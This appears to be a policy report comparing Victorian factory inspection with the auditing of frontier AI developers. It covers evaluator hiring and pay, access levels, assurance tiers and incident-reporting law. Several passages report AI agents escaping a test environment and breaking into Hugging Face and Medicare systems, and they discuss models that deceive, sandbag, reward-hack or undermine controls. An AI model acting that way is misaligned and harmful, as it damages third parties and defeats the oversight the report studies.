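In 1893 the Home Secretary appointed the first two women factory inspectors, May Abraham and Mary Paterson. For sixty years men had enforced laws that mainly protected women and children. The women inspectors took up matters that their male colleagues had often neglected, such as filthy lavatories and arbitrary deductions from wages. Many of the women they questioned would not have discussed these things with a man.

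Ontario provides more direct evidence. Margaret Carlyle became an inspector there in 1895, on half the men's salary, and made 611 inspections in her first six months. Barber and Brown disagreed about most things, but both reported that she received complaints that would otherwise never have surfaced. Some of this may have been due to having another energetic inspector. Her opinions were closer to Barber's than to Brown's, and she too thought workers were often to blame for their misfortunes. So hiring a woman had more effect on what workers told the inspectorate than on how it treated employers.

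The first medical inspector, Thomas Legge, joined in 1898, appointed by a chief inspector, Arthur Whitelegge, who was also a doctor. Lead poisoning was hard for a layman to detect, because it developed slowly and its early signs, such as stomach pain and tiredness, had many other causes. Doctors had been required to report cases among factory workers since 1895, and Legge could use the reports to find which processes were causing the poisoning. He pressed for fans that drew dust away from the worker and for regular medical examinations. Reported cases roughly halved between 1900 and 1910. Some sick workers may have hidden their symptoms to keep their jobs, but the improvement was probably real, since the inspectorate was looking harder for the disease.

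Women inspectors and medical inspectors could also combine their knowledge. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a woman inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' health. The medical inspector examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. The inspectorate published the warning in its annual report, but Britain did not regulate asbestos dust until 1931.

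## Who inspects frontier AI developers now, and can they hire the people they need?

Several government bodies and a small group of private organisations now examine frontier AI developers, mostly with the developers' agreement. They need people who understand the newest models well enough to find faults that the developer missed or does not want to discuss. The developers compete for the same people and can usually pay them more.

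### The government bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it informs ministers and developers but enforces no statute. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which was its budget for 2025–26. DSIT planned at the time to give it £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If ministers spread the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will add £40 million a year to the planned £60 million, giving the institute £100 million a year.

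The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. California and New York passed laws in 2025 under which frontier developers send safety reports to state officials.

All these bodies have far fewer firms to watch than the factory inspectors, who had about 350 mills per official in 1833, but each firm takes much more work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated in 2024 that collecting the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If six developers each needed a separate team of twelve for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and models that break into other systems on their own, the teams would total 288 people.

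Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States may need hundreds of audit staff. They scaled this estimate to an American industry that was worth $25 billion in 2024 and has grown a great deal since, but they warn that an industry's size is an imperfect guide to how many audits it needs. By their estimate, the British institute is still small for an inspectorate, especially as its technical staff also do research.

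### What the British institute pays

Most technical recruits to the AI Security Institute earn between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. A large part of this pay is a technical allowance on top of the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
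| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top two levels. The maximum of £145,000 does not seem to have risen lately, since an earlier advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, gave the same figure. Since then the institute has raised the top base salary by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount.

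Developers can offer much more than this. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes stark differences in pay between government and the industry, and warns that they can make officials too deferential to firms that might later employ them. He thinks governments can still recruit by offering people the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. That offer should work better for a regulator that can delay a model's release than for an institute that can only give advice.

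The British institute has nevertheless hired senior people from the industry. Its chief technology officer in mid-2026, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and direct contact with the Prime Minister's office. So some very capable people will accept lower pay, though we can't tell from those who joined how many others turned the job down.

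The institute could probably afford to pay its specialists more. If 100 of them earned the maximum salary, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year, a quarter of its £66 million budget. It also has to pay for other staff, computing and research grants, but the pay ceiling seems to result more from government policy than from a shortage of money.

### The private evaluators

The most prominent private evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to an employee's. This report calls them embedded assessors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

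On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of all four organisations but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

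METR is working inside both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

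Parliament dealt with family ties of this kind in 1844 by barring factory occupiers' close relatives from hearing factory cases. But a strict rule can leave nobody to do the work, as happened at Leigh in 1872, when a similar rule disqualified every magistrate. If evaluators turned away everyone who had worked for a developer or had a spouse or close friend at one, they might lose many of their best people. It would be more practical to make staff disclose such ties and keep them off assessments of that company.

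Embedded assessors may also grow too friendly with the staff around them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

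The Victorian examples are mixed on whether closeness to industry makes inspectors lenient. Horner dined with manufacturers but still prosecuted them, and Ballard, the resident alkali inspector at St Helens, showed no sign of leniency. But Robert Angus Smith spent holidays on a manufacturer's yacht, and a royal commission thought he had preferred advice to prosecution for too long. Evaluators could limit this risk by moving their staff between companies every year or two, though each move would lose some of the knowledge that makes an embedded assessor useful.

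### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

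- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved

The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into other systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that putting these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding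 and that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
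| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the board committees will review whether their own companies have complied with the accord. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditor's work has no deadline. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before an outsider had finished checking anything.

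The best argument for the accord is speed. Curi reports a general consensus that Washington is unlikely to act quickly, but little more than two months after signing, the six companies had agreed to appoint auditors by the end of the year. A White House official told her that the companies have the most expertise. Both points are fair, but mill owners knew more about spinning than any inspector did, and many still broke the law when nobody outside the mill could check.

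The deadline may also worsen the shortage of evaluators. Six companies have to appoint auditors by the same date, and two of them already share one evaluator, METR. Good evaluators could use this to demand better terms. But a company in a hurry could hire a firm with little experience of frontier models, and nothing in the accord would prevent it.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, and independent review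 of the auditors' own work, with accreditation where appropriate.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if developers had to use accredited auditors. That is a reason for caution about her remedy, but the gap she describes seems real, since Mascellino's detailed account of the accord includes no definition of an auditor or of independence. Desai also concedes that neither experience in assurance nor technical skill qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

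The factory inspectors had the same problem with certifying surgeons, many of whom relied on mill owners for work, until the 1844 Act let the inspectors appoint and remove them. The surgeons remained private doctors, but mill owners no longer chose which of them examined the children.

Without a common rule on evaluators' independence, developers set their own. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally, and Anthropic decides who meets these requirements. METR easily meets the financial requirement if it takes no money from developers. A large consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI is harder to judge, because it may earn far more from its relationship with a developer than from the audit.

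### Public staff, private auditors or both

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, eight mainly American and one European. The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The study describes four kinds of auditor, and the table adds a nineteenth-century example of each.

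| Who does the checking | Who chooses them | Main weakness | Nineteenth-century example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public officials | The government | Slow to hire and expand | Factory inspectors |
| Private auditors | A public body | Slow tendering, and outside work for the firms they audit | Certifying surgeons after 1844 |
| Private auditors | The company | Lenient, to keep the client | Boiler inspectors in Manchester |
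| The company's own staff | The company | Loyal to their employer | Clerks who kept the mill registers |

Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. They also did more where the industry had only a few large firms, because officials could keep up with the work. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity are examples. Regulators left more of the work to private auditors for radio devices, which come in huge numbers and do relatively little harm.

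Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step method for choosing an auditor. A government should first ask whether an audit is critical enough to need an auditor the company did not choose. It should then ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Finally, it should pick the type of auditor that fits both answers. For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could handle most reviews of a company's management and security, as well as standard tests of a model's answers.

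Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study, which describes how governments divide the work now, does not measure which arrangement works best. Governments don't always match inspection to danger. Parliament left steam boilers to private inspectors for decades, partly because those inspectors lobbied against a public service, while explosions killed hundreds of people.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the case for private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. They argue that governments should not have to supply all the expertise and agility that the work demands, and that companies should not grade their own homework. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get some of the work. But many of their proposals would restrict auditors too:

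- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a favourable one.
- People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait for a period, in both directions.
- An accreditation programme would certify auditors at different levels and for different specialities.
- An "auditor of auditors" would be able to withdraw accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which polices the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

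They also want the pool of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality. Where no single organisation has all the skills, several could work together or subcontract parts of an audit. This would help meet the need Chiodo identifies for an audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. When mill owners judged other mill owners between 1833 and 1844, they usually imposed the lowest fine they could. Competing AI labs might be harsher, since each would gain from a bad report on the other, but their rivalry also makes them unlikely to open their models to each other.

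A mix of public and private inspection looks best, as long as a public body chooses the auditors. Private organisations can pay more than the civil service and already employ many of the experts. Their main weakness is that a developer can drop an auditor who causes trouble. A public body could remove much of the resulting pressure on auditors by assigning them to companies and paying them from a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues urge exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the firms they audit.

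Governments would still need their own experts, because an official who doesn't understand a test cannot tell whether an auditor did it well. The historical support for a mixed system is modest and comes mainly from the German boiler associations and the certifying surgeons. Nobody has measured how much the 1844 reform improved the surgeons' certificates.

### Hiring rules from the factory office

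Most of the factory office's trouble came from badly paid deputies who handled cash. AI evaluators collect no fines, so low pay is more likely to leave them short of staff than to lead to theft. Computing is a closer parallel to the inspectors' unpaid travel costs. It is expensive, and developers can supply it free. The British institute has priority access to the government's own supercomputers.

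But the package that gave it another £120 million also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers may be less willing to back a strict inspector against companies that support one of their laboratories, even though the lab is not an inspectorate and the credits may do a lot of good. Inspectors should pay for their own computing, as the Home Office eventually paid for its deputies' travel. The evidence that this would keep them independent is weak, because Horner accepted hospitality and still prosecuted, and the deputies' travel allowances began in the same year as their new powers of entry.

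Researchers who leave a developer often own shares in it, which may be hard to sell while the company is private. An inspector who held such shares would lose money by delaying the company's next model. A ban on such holdings is easy to defend, and Parliament imposed one on certifying surgeons in 1844. To avoid losing good candidates, an inspectorate could have recruits inspect only other companies until they had sold their shares. It should also ban gifts, including free credits for personal use, since outsiders cannot tell a harmless favour from a bribe.

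On whether to hire from industry, the alkali and mines inspectorates are better guides for AI than the factory inspectorate, because their work also required specialists. The factory inspectors of the 1850s thought that people who already knew the factory system made the worst deputies, but an outsider inspecting AI might not recognise a dangerous result. The railway inspectorate avoided hiring from industry by recruiting army engineers, and governments can do the same on a smaller scale by recruiting from their intelligence agencies. In mid-2026 the interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By the end of November the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

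The need for specialists also varies within an audit. Someone with a background in accounting or cybersecurity can check whether a developer followed its own procedures, so an AI inspectorate could save its scarce machine-learning experts for tests only they can run. Stein and colleagues find that more than 70 per cent of audit staff at the US Food and Drug Administration are technical specialists, while regulators that mainly oversee private auditors can rely more on generalists.

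The factory record is weakest on inspectors who leave for industry. The best-known inspectors stayed until they retired, fell ill or died, so their careers reveal little about officials who hope for a job with a firm they inspect. The one-year bar in the 1840 railway law covered only people coming in from the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who leave, which would remove some of the temptation. It would also deter applicants in a field that changes every few months, unless the inspectorate paid them while they waited.

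**Training.** New factory inspectors learned by accompanying experienced ones, and from 1906 they took their law examination after two years in the job. AI inspectorates could copy the apprenticeship by placing recruits with METR or another established evaluator. A test after two years would be less useful, because much of what recruits learned at the start would be out of date. The British institute gives staff five days a year for learning and money for courses and conferences. That seems very little for keeping up with frontier research, although many staff also learn from their daily work.

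The chance of promotion gave good deputies in the factory inspectorate a reason to stay, but Redgrave and Baker's long quarrel over seniority showed the need for a clear chain of command. At the British institute, the two highest pay levels have the same base salary, so the last promotion adds nothing to the pension contribution, which is a minor flaw. Promoting inspectors for keeping developers happy, or for the number of faults they report, would be worse because either would distort their judgement.

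Daniel Webster, the corrupt superintendent, kept his job by persuading the Home Secretary to move him to new districts. The modern civil service guards against this by keeping a register of people who were dismissed for internal fraud, or who resigned before it could dismiss them, and barring them from government jobs for five years. Private evaluators would need an accrediting body to do the same.

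A register does nothing about inspectors who are honest but lenient, such as James Stuart in Scotland or Robert Barber in Ontario. Their superiors could have noticed how few prosecutions they brought, but could not easily have known whether the factories were safe. An AI inspectorate can check its assessors more directly by having a second team repeat a sample of each assessor's tests without seeing the first results.

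## What can AI inspectors see, demand and publish?

Outside assessors at two frontier AI developers can now see more than any Western law entitles an official to see. But the companies admit them by agreement, limit their access and keep some control over what is published. Among Western frontier AI laws, only the European Union's lets officials demand a developer's documents and then test its model themselves. California relies mainly on what developers choose to report, and New York will do much the same from January 2027.

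### From the customer's view to the company's files

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model processes a user's question through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for each possible next word. Most leading models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers usually see only the answer and perhaps a summary of that reasoning.

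| Level of access | What the inspector gets | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers, as a customer has | That the model can do something dangerous |
| Grey-box | Word probabilities, raw chains of thought, versions with the safety filters off | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| White-box | The weights and the calculations in the inner layers | Signs of lying, hidden objectives or deliberate underperformance |
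| Company records | Training data, logs, incident files, interviews with staff | How the company built and used the model, and whether it followed its own rules |

Black-box tests are better at proving danger than safety. An inspector who gets a model to write a working cyberattack has proved that it can, but if the inspector fails, someone who asks more cleverly might still succeed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

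The timing of a test matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises testing only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using it for months, and some of the worst risks arise during that period. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into another company's systems. Apollo Research points out that a final test could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

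Company records can reveal things that no test of the model would. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal documents from Anthropic, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what such access can add. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but its readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

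An assessor with black-box access and company documents is in much the same position as a factory superintendent before 1844, who could read the register in the counting-house but not enter the workroom.

### How much access is enough?

Developers resist giving deep access because it could expose trade secrets or private data. Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how deep each probe's access to a model went, how many of the model's answers it was given and how large the probe was.

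Their main result is that an auditor's needs depend on the question. Extra data and computing helped more than extra access in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, because the model's answers already contain the necessary information. Access mattered most in detecting a developer who answers a test question with the model's response to a different question. With only the model's final yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than guessing, however much data it had. This trick resembles the swapping of age certificates in the mills. Like the surgeons who kept duplicates, an AI auditor needs something to compare the answer with.

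The third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The score in the table is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No inner layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One inner layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

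A probe with access to one inner layer did slightly better with 100 transcripts than a probe without that access did with 3,000. Almost all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A regulator might therefore get most of what it needs for this task without asking for the whole model, which should make the request easier to accept.

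The probes scored high only on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which someone had instructed the model to deceive. On other kinds, the average score fell to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and for some kinds more access made the results worse. The language models had at most 72 billion weights, and the first two tasks used tiny models built for the experiment. The measured trade-offs between access and data therefore probably won't carry over to frontier models, but the finding that different questions need different access seems likely to hold.

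### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests through ordinary access, company documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
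| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some access to internals, samples of logs, repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, any relevant employee | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

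The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At the second, the auditor looks at direct evidence but assumes the company isn't actively lying. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called the first level the best of current practice and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if companies and governments soon invested heavily in the methods.

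Factory inspectors could arrive unannounced from 1833, but this framework includes unannounced inspections only at its top level, which is not yet feasible. Most of the difficulty lies in the hardware checks and secure logging that this level also requires. Surprise visits need no new technology, so a government could introduce them much sooner. They would achieve little without access to the company's systems, however, because an inspector who walked into an AI company's office would mostly see desks and screens.

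Audits also go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards and major releases came roughly every 110 days. Findings about who can approve or stop a release last longest and cost least. A small inspectorate could reasonably check governance once a year and models more often.

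### Inside Anthropic

Until recently, developers had the final say over what METR published about them. The developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

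The new terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 are much better for the evaluator. Six METR staff have access close to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. The company cannot veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

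METR's report of 5 November shows how much a right to redact can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

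The public got a clear estimate, a range and a warning about the missing evidence, far more than it would have learned from outside. But nobody else can check METR's reasoning. The August review needed no cuts, but it relied on a single company report. The later work drew on many kinds of internal data. An evaluator with deeper access will probably have more evidence that it cannot publish.

### Inside OpenAI

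OpenAI's four agreements are narrower. Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), like Mowshowitz, found the pilot much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised.

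Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They will see raw chains of thought, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier tests, and can use at least one unreleased model. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

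Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because Apollo Research argues for embedded assessment partly because of the danger such models pose. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can hear disputes. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation under assessment.

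*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that gives Apollo Research more time and a wider subject. A team of six will spend four months looking for models that try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will examine training, testing and internal use, and assess whether anyone could detect such an attempt from a model's reasoning.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
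|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Agreed scope across training, tests and internal use | Selected models, tests and records |
| Limits on publishing | Some redactions, no veto | OpenAI can redact and ask for delay | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Both OpenAI assessors can publicly disclose the limits on their work. Apollo Research can explain the conditions it worked under, and Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A company that refuses an important request will therefore have to expect questions about it, although disclosure doesn't replace the missing evidence.

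### The dispute over publication

The companies began with broader promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter that month, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set conditions for embedding evaluators.

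*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that OpenAI and Anthropic then privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

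The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR works inside both companies, and an evaluator could help a rival by remembering which training method had worked. A ban on working for two companies at once would reduce that risk but make evaluators harder to find, because few organisations can do the work. Having employees watch the evaluators is harder to defend. Parliament let factory inspectors question workers in private from 1844, and staff at an AI company may also speak less freely in front of a colleague who reports to management.

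Reuters published its story on 13 October, and Anthropic announced its no-veto terms for METR two days later. That timing doesn't prove that publicity changed the terms, because the talks were already moving quickly.

The factory inspectors sent their reports to the Home Secretary, who often told Horner to revise his drafts, but mill owners had no right to edit the reports. An AI evaluator could come closer to this independence from the company it evaluates by sending its full report to a public body and publishing a version without the trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators the unredacted report in some cases. Officials could then see whether a redaction protected a secret or only spared the company embarrassment. But Wills warns that holding such valuable secrets would make officials a target for hackers.

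### What the law lets officials demand

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | What officials can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Documents on request, tests of the model, reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public safety plans, regular summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports |
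| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Public safety plans, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 | Would add audit requirements |

The EU's powers are the strongest. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documents and any other information needed to check its compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if that information is not enough or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can ask for access to the source code. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

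A factory inspector could walk into a mill without reading anything first, whereas the AI Office generally has to start with documents. Neither article gives it a right to enter a developer's offices, but it could learn more from a well-chosen request for logs than from walking around the building. The more serious weakness is that officials have to know what to ask for, and they might never request the records of a training run they have not heard of.

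SB 53 gives Californian officials no comparable right to test a model. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These documents have the same basic weakness as the factory register, because the company under inspection writes them. An inspector could at least check the register by counting the children it listed.

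Wills's proposal for supervision goes furthest. Developers would have to accept supervision before training a model above a certain size. Officials could review internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask about unannounced models. This comes closest to combining the factory inspector's right of entry with an embedded assessor's knowledge, but no Western law yet gives officials those powers over AI companies.

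### Incidents and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

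California's reporting law would probably not have helped. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, and that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. An intrusion into a health portal that injured nobody probably wouldn't qualify either. If the law had covered the intrusion and OpenAI had noticed it in June, the company would have had to report it by mid-July.

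The RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates slowly can therefore report long after the incident without missing the deadline.

The accident rule of 1844 was easier to apply because it depended on how long the worker was away, so nobody had to judge how serious the injury was. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent enters a computer system without permission, even if it does no harm. This would produce many trivial reports, and Horner's successors wanted to stop the reporting of minor accidents for that reason. But a small intrusion can reveal the same fault as a large one, and a short automated notice would cost a software company very little.

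An official also needs the power to investigate once a report arrives. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, carried out by three researchers in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The certifying surgeon of 1844 did not have his questions set by the mill owner, although his task was narrower.

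### Staff who report

Workers' tips were among the factory inspectors' best sources. AI inspectors will need them just as much, because employees know which tests a company skipped and which models it has not disclosed. SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

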